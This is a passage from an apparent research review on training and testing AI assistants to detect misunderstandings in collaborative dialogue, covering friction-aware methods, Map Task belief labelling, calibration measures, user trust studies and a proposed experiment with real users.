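| Both terms | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.0% |

The description alone helped only on the simulated conversations. Using both terms worked best everywhere, but most of the improvement on DeliData came from comparisons with IPO. Against DPO, the full version won 75.6% of the time and the version without descriptions won 74.0%. The combination might work because the description adds information, or because the model trains on each pair in two forms. Training with descriptions taken from the wrong conversations would help distinguish these explanations.

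### Partners who ignore or change an intervention

A group may not do what an intervention suggests. Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, model this with a modified-action Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, the action an agent chooses is the one that takes effect. In the modified version, someone else can change it first. If $\pi^I$ is the assistant's policy, $\pi^C$ is the partners' and $s$ is the conversation so far, the probability that action $a$ takes effect is

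$$P_A(a \mid s) = \sum_{a'} \pi^I(a' \mid s)\,\pi^C(a \mid s, a')$$

Suppose the group has already chosen A and 4, and the assistant always suggests turning over the 7. If the group replaces the 4 with the 7 in 60% of cases and chooses all three cards in the rest, it gets the right answer only 60% of the time. The assistant was correct to suggest the 7, but it didn't tell the group to drop the 4.

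The study proves that DPO and IPO find the best policy only when nobody changes the assistant's actions. It presents FAAF as more robust, but the theory gives little reason to expect FAAF to avoid this problem. FAAF's loss also has no term for the partners' response, and the study shows that with $\Delta R$ alone, FAAF is the same as IPO with a belief description.

In the experiment, separate copies of GPT-4o-mini played the members of each group, and a trained assistant intervened at every turn. The researchers ran 50 ten-turn conversations for each task and method. In a second condition, they instructed the group members to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it. "Common ground" here is the number of claims about the task that the members agreed on, as extracted by GPT-4o.

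| | DPO, normal partners | FAAF, normal partners | DPO, partners told to ignore it | FAAF, partners told to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards: correct solutions | 41.8% | 48.5% | 42.8% | 52.6% |
| Blocks: claims agreed by the end | 5.71 | 5.14 | 5.76 | 8.30 |
| Blocks: average share of agreed claims that were wrong | 16.6% | 7.1% | 8.4% | 7.8% |
| Blocks: agreed claims, adjusted for errors | 4.91 | 4.58 | 5.33 | 7.82 |

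With normal partners, DPO produced more agreement about the blocks than FAAF but more than twice the error rate, which shows why agreement alone is a poor measure of success. But on the study's combined measure, which rewards agreement and discounts errors, DPO scored slightly higher than FAAF. FAAF had a clear advantage on the blocks only when the partners were told to ignore it.

Surprisingly, FAAF did better when its partners were instructed to disregard its advice. Nath and colleagues suggest that the partners kept rephrasing the same claims, and that the evaluation counted this as common ground. If so, part of the improvement reflects repetition. The partners may also have taken in the advice despite their instructions. The study had no group without an assistant, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from discussion alone.

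### Training the partner to judge advice

Sometimes an intervention is wrong and the partner should ignore it. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, train the models that receive interventions. In their example, the cards are U, S, 8 and 9, and the assistant suggests turning over the 8, which can't test the rule. A good partner would reject the suggestion and choose U and 9.

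Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), adds a second penalty to the usual RLHF objective. The model reads the same intervention twice, once normally and once with a notice that the suggestion "will definitely not improve your performance". The penalty is

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_C(\cdot \mid s, a)\,\|\,\pi_C(\cdot \mid s^{\mathrm{CF}}, a)\big)$$

where $\pi_C$ is the partner's policy, $a$ is the intervention, $s$ is the normal conversation and $s^{\mathrm{CF}}$ is the version with the notice. Suppose the model would follow a suggestion 80% of the time normally but only 20% of the time after the notice. The divergence is 0.83, and with $\lambda = 0.2$ the penalty is 0.17. If it would follow the suggestion 80% of the time in both cases, presumably because it sees for itself that the idea is good, the penalty is zero.

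A model could avoid the penalty by ignoring everyone. Only the reward for solving the task teaches it to accept useful advice, so the balance between the two, set by $\lambda$, matters. In tests on the cards, $\lambda = 0.2$ worked best. At 0.01, the model was poor at telling good advice from bad, and at 1.0 it put consistency ahead of the task.

The researchers rewarded correct answers during training but not agreement. They had tried rewarding consensus and found that it often made the partners' claims less accurate.

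They then ran 100 conversations per task, with GPT-4o as the assistant throughout. On the blocks task, where the score multiplies the number of agreed claims by the share that are correct, ICR scored 14.06 and the next best method, DPO, scored 9.56. When the partners could exchange only structured statements instead of free text, ICR scored 10.87 and PPO scored 7.81. On the cards task, where a partly correct answer earns partial credit, ICR scored 0.88 and DPO scored 0.82.

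ICR also led on what the study calls common ground in the card task, with 3.35 against 2.94 for PPO. This score counts the new types of solution raised in the conversation, so a group could do well by considering many ideas and agreeing on none. The lead is also uncertain, because the margins of error are about 0.2 on each side. The study didn't systematically vary the quality of the advice, so the higher scores could come from ICR partners sorting good suggestions from bad or from better reasoning about the tasks.

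Simulated partners let researchers replay the same problem with different assistants, which would be expensive with people. They may respond very differently from people, though. GPT-4o-mini's training data probably included the card puzzle and its solution, so an assistant may only need to prompt the model to recall the answer. A person may be embarrassed to change her mind or tired of being questioned. The simulated partners also state opinions about the cards but may have no settled beliefs for an intervention to change. ICR narrowed the test further by pairing its partners only with others trained in the same way.

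### What newer studies add

In FAAF's tasks, everyone can see the same cards or blocks. Zhu and colleagues point out that this makes conflicts easier to find, because one record of the conversation contains nearly all the evidence. When two people have different maps, a single description of the conflict may miss what one of them sees.

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) simulates such a task. Three "directors" each see one side of a target structure and tell a builder which blocks to place. Among 15 models, stronger reasoning didn't reliably lead to better coordination, and clearer messages from individual directors didn't guarantee a better structure. A model that learns to write better interventions may therefore still fail to improve the group's result.

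*Flout at Your Own Risk* (VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy, 2026) used the same simulation to estimate how much difficulty communication adds. With GPT-5.4-mini, a single builder that could see all three views completed about 93% of the structure. When directors had to give the builder instructions, the figure fell to 46%, even though every model could still see all three views. Only the single builder received a list of valid moves at each step, so communication may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that having to communicate can make models perform much worse even when none of them lacks information.

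*Mind the Gap*, by Zhu and colleagues, is the most direct sequel to FAAF. In its tests, friction preference pairing (FPP), the method closest to FAAF, failed because it taught the model to intervene in every case, including the 158 where nothing was wrong. FAR and FTR did better than DPO, but an untrained model did about as well as both when its prompt included a short summary of the observable beliefs, and adding a few worked examples improved it further. For a capable model, information about the participants' beliefs may matter more than special training in how to respond.

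## Can a test detect a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed?

In a silent divergence, two people mean different things but carry on as if they agreed. The transcript shows no conflict, unlike the transcript of an argument about which card to turn over. To test whether a program can detect a silent divergence, researchers need conversations in which they can work out separately what each person meant. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhu and colleagues use conversations about pairs of maps that don't quite match.

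### Two maps that differ

The conversations come from the Map Task, a collection published in 1991. HCRC, a research centre at the universities of Edinburgh and Glasgow, recorded 64 Glasgow students in 128 conversations. One student, the giver, has a map with a route on it. The other, the follower, has a map of the same area without the route and must draw the route from the giver's spoken directions. Neither can see the other's map. They know the maps differ but have to discover how.

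About half the landmarks are the same on both maps. Others appear on only one map or have a different name on each. Sixteen appear twice on the giver's map and once on the follower's, and these cause the most trouble. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025), in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, labelled 13,077 referring expressions, the phrases people use to pick out a landmark. The two students had different landmarks in mind for 12.0% of the references to duplicated landmarks, compared with 0.2% for identical ones. Duplicated landmarks account for 115 of the 239 misunderstandings.

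In one conversation, the giver's map has two vast meadows and the follower's has only the upper one. The giver mentions a meadow, meaning the lower one. The follower checks that it is a vast meadow, and the giver confirms. They are now thinking of different meadows. The follower then happens to say that the meadow is just below the blacksmith's, and the giver accepts this, so they both now mean the upper one. Later the giver mentions the lower meadow again, and the follower can't find it.

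Such relapses are common. In *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, Zhu and colleagues followed each landmark through each conversation. For duplicated landmarks, 38.9% of pairs reached agreement and then lost it, compared with 9.9% for identical ones. The students were good at repairing misunderstandings, and the researchers found only 15 cases in which someone switched to a different landmark without checking. But the maps were still ambiguous, so a misunderstanding could return at the next mention. An assistant would therefore have to remember that a phrase is ambiguous even after clearing it up once.

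### Four beliefs and five patterns

*Mind the Gap* records four beliefs for each referring expression. The two first-order beliefs are which landmark the speaker means and which one the listener takes it to be. The two second-order beliefs are which landmark the speaker thinks the listener has in mind and which one the listener thinks the speaker meant.

Suppose the giver's map has two parked vans and the follower's has only the lower one. The giver says "go to the parked van". The four beliefs can then form five patterns:

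| Pattern | Giver means | Follower takes it as | Giver thinks follower has in mind | Follower thinks giver meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Silent divergence | upper | lower | upper | lower |
| Only the giver has noticed | upper | lower | lower | lower |
| Only the follower has noticed | upper | lower | upper | upper |
| Both have noticed | upper | lower | lower | upper |

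In a silent divergence, which the paper calls "silent intent fixing", each person thinks they both mean the same van, so neither has a reason to ask. The question about bank hours fits this pattern if we treat the chatbot as having beliefs.

The follower's two beliefs are hard to tell apart because understanding a phrase usually just means forming a belief about what the speaker meant. They can differ if the follower has already drawn a line to the lower van and then starts to suspect that the giver meant a different van.

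### How GPT-5 inferred the beliefs

Li and colleagues had GPT-5 read the transcripts, with information about both maps, and infer which landmark each person had in mind. Nobody had asked the students what they were thinking. GPT-5 labelled 72.1% of the expressions as aligned and 1.8% as misunderstood. The other 26.0% were "pending", mostly because the listener had not yet settled on a landmark. One of the researchers checked 504 expressions from three conversations and found errors in 28.

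GPT-5 missed a misunderstanding that lasted for nearly half of one conversation, in which the giver mistook the finish for the start. The researchers attribute this partly to "omniscient bias", meaning that a labeller that can see both maps may overestimate how much each person knows.

Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5 again to infer the second-order beliefs. The model could use later remarks, such as a correction, as evidence of what someone had believed earlier. That makes sense for labelling old recordings, but an assistant in a live conversation has to decide before it hears the correction.

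To check these labels, one person labelled 60 expressions without seeing GPT-5's answers. The annotator and GPT-5 agreed on 82% of the speakers' second-order beliefs and 80% of the listeners' (kappas of 0.80 and 0.77), which is good agreement on a subtle judgement. However, the annotator was one of the paper's authors and, like GPT-5, could see both maps. The result shows that an expert and GPT-5 interpret the conversations similarly, but both could be wrong about what the students believed.

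HCRC has published better evidence: the followers' finished maps, with a score for how far each drawn route strays from the giver's. An unrepaired misunderstanding about a landmark near the route should often show up as a detour. Zhu and colleagues don't report checking for this. Records of where each student was looking are another source of evidence, and *Gaze as Evidence for Common Grounding* (2026) has matched them to the labels in 46 of the conversations.

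### How many misunderstandings did the method find?

The test conversations contain 69 expressions that the earlier labels mark as misunderstood. The four-belief method found 45 of them, a recall of 65.2%. According to the paper, the method's first-order beliefs come from those earlier labels, but this can't be true of the recall test, because comparing the labelled landmarks would have found all 69. GPT-5 must have inferred the first-order beliefs again. The beliefs it inferred matched the earlier labels for 64.1% of speakers and 80.6% of listeners.

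When Zhu and colleagues removed the patterns that involve second-order beliefs, recall fell to 26.1%, or 18 of the 69. A fallback rule that looks for duplicated landmarks found all 18. They conclude that the method depends on second-order beliefs.

The five patterns suggest that a program can detect a misunderstanding without second-order beliefs. In every pattern except the aligned one, the speaker and the listener have different landmarks in mind. Recall fell because the researchers discarded whole patterns, including the first-order mismatch in each. A program that compared only the two first-order beliefs would have caught the 27 misunderstandings that the researchers lost. Second-order beliefs are still useful for deciding what to do, because they indicate who has noticed. A follower who has spotted the problem will probably speak up, but a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed may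 continue until someone else steps in.

The paper doesn't report precision, but its other figures imply an upper limit of 0.375. In the training experiment, the method marked 120 test expressions as cases where the participants' beliefs diverged, and at most 45 of these can be misunderstandings according to the earlier labels. Some of the other 75 may still have been worth asking about, because the earlier labels mark every expression in this test set as either misunderstood or pending. That is also why the set's misunderstanding rate is 9.1%, five times the rate in the full collection. Ordinary conversation has far more cases where nothing is wrong, so even a low rate of false alarms could far outnumber the real misunderstandings.

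### Does it help to see both maps?

Zhu and colleagues argue in *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* that a model detects misunderstandings better from one person's point of view than from both. When GPT-5 had both maps and had to judge whether the students meant the same landmark, it caught only 35% of the misunderstandings. It did far better with only the giver's map, but the question was easier. It had to judge whether the phrase could fit more than one landmark on that map, which only requires spotting a duplicate.

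In a fairer version of the test, a model identified the landmark once from each map, and the researchers flagged the expression if the two answers differed. This method caught all 13 of the misunderstandings that the students soon repaired, while GPT-5, given both maps at once, caught 12. The paper doesn't report how many false alarms either method raised.

Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, kept the question the same and changed only what the model could see. Their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, is small and can read images. These are the shares of its judgements that were correct:

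| What the model saw | Aligned expressions | Misunderstood expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 59.0% | 47.3% |
| Transcript and both maps | 82.2% | 45.6% |
| Transcript and giver's map | 87.9% | 37.2% |
| Transcript and follower's map | 87.2% | 25.5% |

Giving the model a single map made it worse at detecting misunderstandings, which is evidence against a general advantage for one point of view. With any map, it became more likely to answer that the students agreed, apparently because it treated a landmark they could both be discussing as one they had already agreed on. It was also very confident when it was wrong. Results differed for other small models, and one became more cautious when given the maps.

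### Turning beliefs into a friction score

Zhu and colleagues use the patterns to calculate harmful friction, F−, from fixed values. Suppose the follower confidently says "okay" to the wrong van, with an average amount of the task left. Then

$$F^- = 0.15(0.05) + 0.20(0.05) + 0.30(0.55) + 0.35(0.95) = 0.515$$

The first number in each term is a weight. The bracketed values are uncertainty, contradiction, hazard and value conflict, in that order. Uncertainty and contradiction are low because the follower sounds sure and raises no objection. Value conflict is at its highest because nobody has noticed the mismatch.

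Now suppose the follower hesitates and objects, so both people know about the problem. Uncertainty rises to 0.55 and contradiction to 0.85, while value conflict falls to 0.25. The total is 0.505, almost the same as before, so the score barely separates a misunderstanding that nobody has noticed from one the pair is already sorting out. The pair needs an assistant much more in the first case.

Useful friction, F+, comes from a table of values. Verifying what someone meant scores 0.95 in a silent divergence, 0.80 in an open dispute and 0.10 when the pair clearly agrees. The researchers chose all the values by hand, but changing them by up to 20% barely changed the order of the patterns, so the exact values matter less than the decision about which situations should score high. (One sentence in the paper swaps the names F− and F+, but the formulas use them as they are used here.)

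### Did training on friction help?

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, to take part in the conversations. It read the conversation so far and a short summary of its own beliefs, then had to either answer or intervene. An intervention was warranted in 120 of the 278 test cases.

They compared DPO with three methods that use the friction score. FAR adds the score to the reward, FTR lets training change the model more where F− is high, and FPP uses the score to build preference pairs. DPO's pairs also reflected the belief patterns, but its loss didn't include the score. Calibration here compares the model's confidence with whether its decision to intervene was right, and lower ECE and Brier scores are better.

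| Method | F1 | ECE, intervention warranted | ECE, not warranted | Brier score, warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.344 | 0.432 | 0.148 | 0.411 |
| FAR | 0.416 | 0.227 | 0.208 | 0.281 |
| FTR | 0.417 | 0.178 | 0.220 | 0.293 |
| FPP | 0.603 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

FPP has the highest F1 only because it intervened in all 278 cases, so F1 alone can't rank these methods. Intervening at random in half the cases would score about 0.46, which is higher than FAR or FTR, and doing so in 40% of cases would match them. FAR and FTR may still be better than chance at identifying the right cases if they intervene less than 40% of the time, but the paper doesn't report how often they intervene.

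The calibration results have a similar weakness. FPP is perfectly calibrated where intervention is warranted because it always intervenes. FAR and FTR are better calibrated than DPO in those cases but worse where no intervention is needed. Over all 278 cases, FAR is better calibrated than DPO (ECE of 0.152 against 0.174), but FTR is slightly worse (0.189).

The way the researchers counted interventions also makes F1 hard to interpret. A program identified interventions by simple rules, but it recognised only 9.3% of the repairs they had taken from the recordings. A model that learned to repair misunderstandings as the students did might therefore get no credit for it. For FPP, the researchers added words such as "sorry" or "no" to the start of unrecognised repairs.

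The cases may also favour methods trained on friction. The beliefs that GPT-5 infers from the conversations determine which interventions are warranted, and the same kind of inference supplies the training signal. A method can therefore score well by learning to reproduce GPT-5's inferences, even if those inferences are wrong.

### How much did the results vary?

Zhu and colleagues trained each method three times from different random starting points. DPO's F1 averaged 0.298 but ranged from 0.152 to 0.398. FAR averaged 0.411 and FTR 0.430, and both varied much less. This consistency is some of the better evidence for the friction methods, since a developer may be able to afford only one training run. Three runs are too few to measure the variation well, though, and DPO scored higher than FAR in one of them (0.398 against 0.383).

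The paper also reports that FAR and FTR were significantly better than DPO in all six comparisons between matching runs. But the margins it gives are for another model's preferences between the methods' replies, not for F1. In the main run, those preferences became inconclusive once the researchers controlled for reply length.

The results for FPP contradict each other, so it is unclear what the trained model did. In the main results it intervenes every time, but in a table of three separate runs its F1 is zero in each.

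To see whether second-order beliefs helped with training, the researchers removed them from the friction score. F1 fell from 0.416 to 0.368 for FAR and from 0.417 to 0.400 for FTR. These comparisons are more direct evidence than the drop in recall, because the training method stayed the same. But they come from one run, and Brier scores were slightly better without second-order beliefs in cases where intervention was warranted.

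### New skill or avoided damage?

The most revealing comparison is with the same model before training.

| Model | F1 with belief summary | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.410 | 0.350 |
| DPO | 0.344 | 0.330 |
| FAR | 0.416 | 0.343 |
| FTR | 0.417 | 0.349 |
| Untrained, with five random examples | 0.510 | not tested |
| Untrained, with five examples chosen by belief pattern | 0.490 | not tested |

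FAR and FTR improved on the untrained model by less than 0.01, so in this run they beat DPO almost entirely because DPO made the model worse. Zhu and colleagues similarly conclude that the two methods mainly preserve an ability the model already had. FTR's average over three runs, 0.430, is consistent with a small gain in skill. Without the summary, however, the untrained model did as well as any of the trained ones.

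Examples in the prompt raised F1 more than training did. Random examples did slightly better than chosen ones, even though only the chosen ones came with an instruction to ask about anything ambiguous. The model may have learned the style of reply that the scoring program recognises, or may just have intervened more often. A program that intervened at random in about 62% of cases would also score 0.51.

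Removing the belief summary lowered F1 by 0.06 to 0.07 for every model except DPO. The summary is supposed to contain only what the participant could know, but it may reveal more. In the paper's example, it calls a landmark "instance #1", a label that the data uses only for duplicated landmarks. A follower has just one and wouldn't know that another exists, so the number could reveal the ambiguity. GPT-5 also had access to both maps and later remarks when it produced the beliefs behind the summary. An assistant would have to work out its partner's meaning during the conversation, and its mistakes could build up.

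### From students with maps to people with chatbots

All of these results come from recorded conversations about maps. Nobody answered the trained models' replies, so the experiment can't show whether an intervention cleared up a misunderstanding or annoyed the other person. The Map Task also makes the problem unusually clear. It has a short list of possible landmarks, and the students knew that their maps differed, whereas the woman in London had no such warning about the date.

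People may also be less careful with a chatbot than the students were with each other. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) cites a 2016 study that found people are less likely to start a repair when they know they are talking to a machine. If so, more misunderstandings would go unnoticed, and an assistant would get fewer of the hesitations and objections that help reveal them.

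### Asking people separately

Another way to find an unnoticed misunderstanding is to ask each person the same question and compare their answers. Liu, Luo and colleagues tried this with live participants in *Illusion of Alignment* (2026). In their example, a manager tells an engineer to learn Torch, meaning an old programming tool that a client still uses. The engineer agrees and spends a week studying its modern successor, PyTorch. Asking both of them a multiple-choice question about which tool to learn would have exposed the mismatch at once.

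They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read a transcript and write such questions. In a study of 18 real work meetings with 43 people, each participant answered the questions alone. When answers differed, the participants judged whether the question had revealed a real disagreement they had not discussed. The trained model found an average of 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4.

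Finding the right question is still difficult. On simulated conversations with planted disagreements, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.495 and the trained model 0.518. When GPT-5.4 could also read the participants' private goals and assumptions, its F1 rose to 0.82. As with the maps, the missing information was mostly what people knew or assumed but hadn't said in the transcript.

This method has an advantage over the four-belief labels because participants state their own views, so no model has to guess them. But asking a question can create the disagreement it seems to reveal. If a form offers four possible deadlines, two colleagues who had no view on the deadline during the meeting may pick different ones and then honestly confirm that they disagree.

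## What would a convincing test with real users look like?

Researchers who study collaborative dialogue mostly infer people's beliefs instead of asking about them. They choose the rules for inferring those beliefs, and two test beds from 2026 show how much the results can depend on these rules.

### Inferring beliefs from what people say and do

In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, groups of four rebuild a structure from large Lego blocks. Three "directors" each have a picture of one side of it, and only the fourth person, the builder, may touch the blocks. A computer generates the structure, so the right answer is known, but no director can work it out alone. The researchers recorded 33 sessions and annotated ten. Nine of the ten groups took seven minutes on average. The other took 54 minutes and failed, so the researchers analysed it separately.

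Annotators coded the speech, gestures and block movements. They also marked whether each participant accepted, doubted or rejected each claim, such as that a green block sits on a red one, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.81). A program then inferred the common ground on the assumption that people believe what they see, say and act on. It counted a claim as common ground once at least two participants accepted it. This rule is much looser than Stalnaker's definition, since two directors can accept the same claim without either knowing that the other does.

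The researchers then asked language models to infer the common ground from the same annotations. They scored the overlap between the model's set of claims, $A$, and the program's set, $B$:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

A score of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Over whole conversations, GPT-5-mini, with GPT-5 as a fallback, scored 0.36. Two much smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families, scored 0.22 and 0.14.

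These models are weak by current standards, but the program's output is also a doubtful target. The structure implied by the program's common ground had an overlap of only 0.37 with what the groups actually built, so a model could disagree with the program and be right. In the group that failed, Qwen and GPT-5 matched the program perfectly because the participants were so confused that there was almost no common ground to find.

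### Two agents can share a false belief

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, replaced the people with two simulated household agents, a robot and a humanoid, each controlled by a language model. The agents start in different rooms and can send each other messages. If $V_i$ is the set of things that agent $i$ has seen, and $B_i$ adds everything its partner has mentioned, then the alignment measure is

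$$\Delta = \frac{|B_0 \cap B_1|}{|B_0 \cup B_1|} - \frac{|V_0 \cap V_1|}{|V_0 \cup V_1|}$$

Subtracting the second fraction removes the overlap that comes from exploring the same rooms, which leaves the part that comes from talking.

Suppose each agent has seen ten objects, six of which both have seen. The overlap in what they have seen is 6/14, or 0.43. If the robot mentions two objects that only it has seen, the overlap in beliefs rises to 8/14, or 0.57, and $\Delta$ is 0.14. If it also mentions eight objects that don't exist, the humanoid's belief set grows to 20. The overlap falls to 8/22, or 0.36, and $\Delta$ is −0.06.

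The same thing happened in the experiment. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, and each message using up a turn, $\Delta$ was −0.15. It rose to 0.19 when the researchers excluded references to things neither agent had seen, which were 66% of all references. Some of these may have been real objects the agents had not found yet, because the researchers counted invented and anticipated objects in one category.

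The negative result also depends on a questionable rule that adds an invented object to the listener's beliefs but not to the speaker's. If the robot in the example also believed that the eight objects existed, the overlap would be 16/22, or 0.73, so a shared false belief would raise the score. In one episode, both agents wrongly came to believe that they had finished a task. A good test therefore has to compare people's beliefs with the truth as well as with each other.

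Talking made the agents look better coordinated. The share of joint decisions in which both chose the same action on the same object fell from 94% to 2%. But the share of tasks they completed fell from 71% to 53%.

### Measures that leave out the user

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy propose five measures for judging an assistant over a whole conversation. They present no large-scale results, and each formula has a weakness as printed.

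| Measure | How to calculate it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Rate of needed questions minus rate of unneeded ones | The best possible score depends on how often questions are needed |
| Calibration | Average gap between confidence and outcome, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong | It can reward overconfidence |
| Repair of contradictions | Number of contradictions followed by a repair | An assistant that contradicts itself more often has more chances to score |
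| Proportionate refusal | Quality of reasons and alternatives when a refusal is warranted, minus the rate of unwarranted refusals | The first part doesn't check that the assistant refused |
| Information efficiency | Expected fall in uncertainty divided by the cost of interventions | One good question can earn a high score even if the assistant misses ten others |

The calibration problem is the most serious. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time. If it honestly states 70% confidence, the average gap between its confidence and each answer's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If it always claims to be certain, the gap is only 0.30. The usual version of expected calibration error avoids this by grouping answers before comparing confidence with accuracy.

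Like the friction score, the five measures don't capture what the user believes. The clarification measure comes closest, because someone has to decide when a question was needed. Researchers could base that decision on what users say they meant, but the proposal doesn't require it.

### Studies that ask people what they believe

In some user studies, researchers have asked participants what they believe, and the results are not reassuring. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people a language model's answers to 40 questions each. For each question, participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right.

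The researchers used AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

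Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". When they kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and those were no more accurate. A test should therefore measure what people do as well as what they believe.

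The models in that study were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports that newer models are still overconfident on average.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use because its participants talked with the assistant. They answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

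When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. People learned which assistant to trust only when they were told the correct answers, which rarely happens during a real chat.

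The questions were unusually hard. In a trial run, people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than tossing a coin, so the exact rates may not carry over to everyday questions. Jones and colleagues also told the models which side to argue, so we can't tell from the study how often an ordinary assistant misleads people. And in both studies the person and the model read the same question, so there was little room for the kind of misunderstanding that sent the woman in London to a closed bank.

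### A proposed test

A better test would combine the separate information of the Lego puzzle with the direct questions of the user studies. The design below is a proposal with invented details.

A participant and an assistant plan a day of deliveries in a fictional town. The participant has a map and some notes from customers, while the assistant has a fuller map and newer opening hours. The researchers write all of this material, so they know the truth. Each session involves twelve decisions:

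- In six, the two sides' information agrees.
- In four, a phrase is ambiguous. For example, the participant's map shows one bakery on Mill Road and the assistant's map shows two.
- In two, the participant's notes are out of date. For example, they say that the chemist closes at six, but it now closes at four.

The ambiguous phrases test whether the assistant works out what the participant means, and the outdated notes test whether it corrects a false belief.

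Participants rate how likely various statements are to be true, such as "the chemist is open at five", before the conversation, halfway through and at the end. They also say which bakery they mean and which one they think the assistant is referring to.

To find out which bakery the assistant is referring to, the researchers ask a copy of the model given the same transcript, so that the question doesn't affect the real conversation. A model's answer may not match its later actions, so the researchers also check the answer against the delivery plan. They can then identify a silent divergence without relying on a model to detect it from the transcript. This matters because Li and colleagues found that some models wrongly detect agreement.

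The researchers randomly assign each participant to one of four assistants, all based on the same model:

- the ordinary preference-trained model
- the same model with a running summary of what the participant seems to know, believe and be unsure of, based only on the conversation so far
- the same model with an instruction to ask a question before every decision
- the same model with an instruction never to ask questions

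The replies should be similar in length and tone. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed people's minds the most. If the assistant with the summary wrote more detailed replies, it might change more beliefs for that reason alone.

Every participant should also face the same decisions. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), people's first answers were right 90% of the time on questions they answered without any input from the model, but only 54% on questions they discussed with it. Comparing final accuracy on the two sets could therefore wrongly suggest that discussion did harm.

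The researchers would measure five outcomes:

- **Task success** is the share of deliveries that would reach the right place while it is open.
- **Accuracy and calibration of beliefs** come from the stated probabilities. Someone who is 80% sure that the chemist is open at five, when it is closed, has a Brier score of 0.64 on that fact. If the assistant corrects her and she lowers this to 10%, her score falls to 0.01.
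- **Time** includes the time participants spend answering the assistant's questions, but not the researchers'.
- **Satisfaction** needs two ratings, one before participants learn how the deliveries went and one after.
- **A delayed retest** a week later asks about the same facts and has participants plan a new route alone.

The retest matters because an assistant can complete the task and leave the participant's false belief in place. It might schedule the chemist for three o'clock without mentioning the new hours. The delivery would arrive on time, and the omission would matter only if the participant needed the hours again. If she planned next week's route from her old notes, she would arrive too late.

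### Which results would count for each side?

The researchers should publish their predictions before they collect any data. These are the most informative possibilities:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Users of the ordinary model are just as satisfied as users of the model with the summary, but have more false beliefs | The critics' claim that ratings miss what users believe |
| The ordinary model leaves users with beliefs as accurate as the model with the summary does | The defence that a preference-trained model already infers enough from the conversation |
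| The model that always asks does as well as the one with the summary, and takes no longer | The view that assistants should ask more, without needing to track beliefs |
| Users with more accurate beliefs are more satisfied, even before they learn how the deliveries went | The defence that ratings can teach a model to inform people |
| The summary improves beliefs at first, but not the deliveries or the retest | The view that the difference has little practical importance |

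None of these comparisons would show that preference training causes the ordinary model's failures. For that, the researchers would need a fifth assistant, the same model before preference training, and it would have to follow instructions well enough for a fair comparison.

### How many people would it take?

Misunderstandings are rare in natural conversation, so studying them as they occur takes a lot of data. At the 9.1% rate in Zhu and colleagues' Map Task test set, finding 100 misunderstandings would take about 1,100 referring expressions.

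Even this estimate is optimistic, because at the 1.8% rate that Li and colleagues found in the full collection, collecting 100 misunderstandings would take about 5,500 expressions, or 54 whole conversations. Comparing four assistants, with 100 misunderstandings each, would take more than 200 conversations.

Planting ambiguities makes the study more efficient and avoids a bias, since an assistant that prevents misunderstandings leaves fewer of them to study. A fair comparison uses the share of all planted phrases that end in a misunderstanding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that share from 25% to 15%, the researchers need about 250 phrases per assistant. At four phrases per session, they need 63 participants for each assistant, or about 250 in total. The true number would be somewhat higher, because a careless participant may misunderstand several phrases. The outdated notes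 provide data more efficiently, because every participant starts with a false belief.

### Does asking about beliefs change them?

If a researcher interrupts the task to ask "Which bakery on Mill Road do you mean?", the participant learns that there may be two. Asking that question is the assistant's job, so the interruption would help an assistant that never asks such questions more than it would help the others, and could hide the difference the study is meant to detect.

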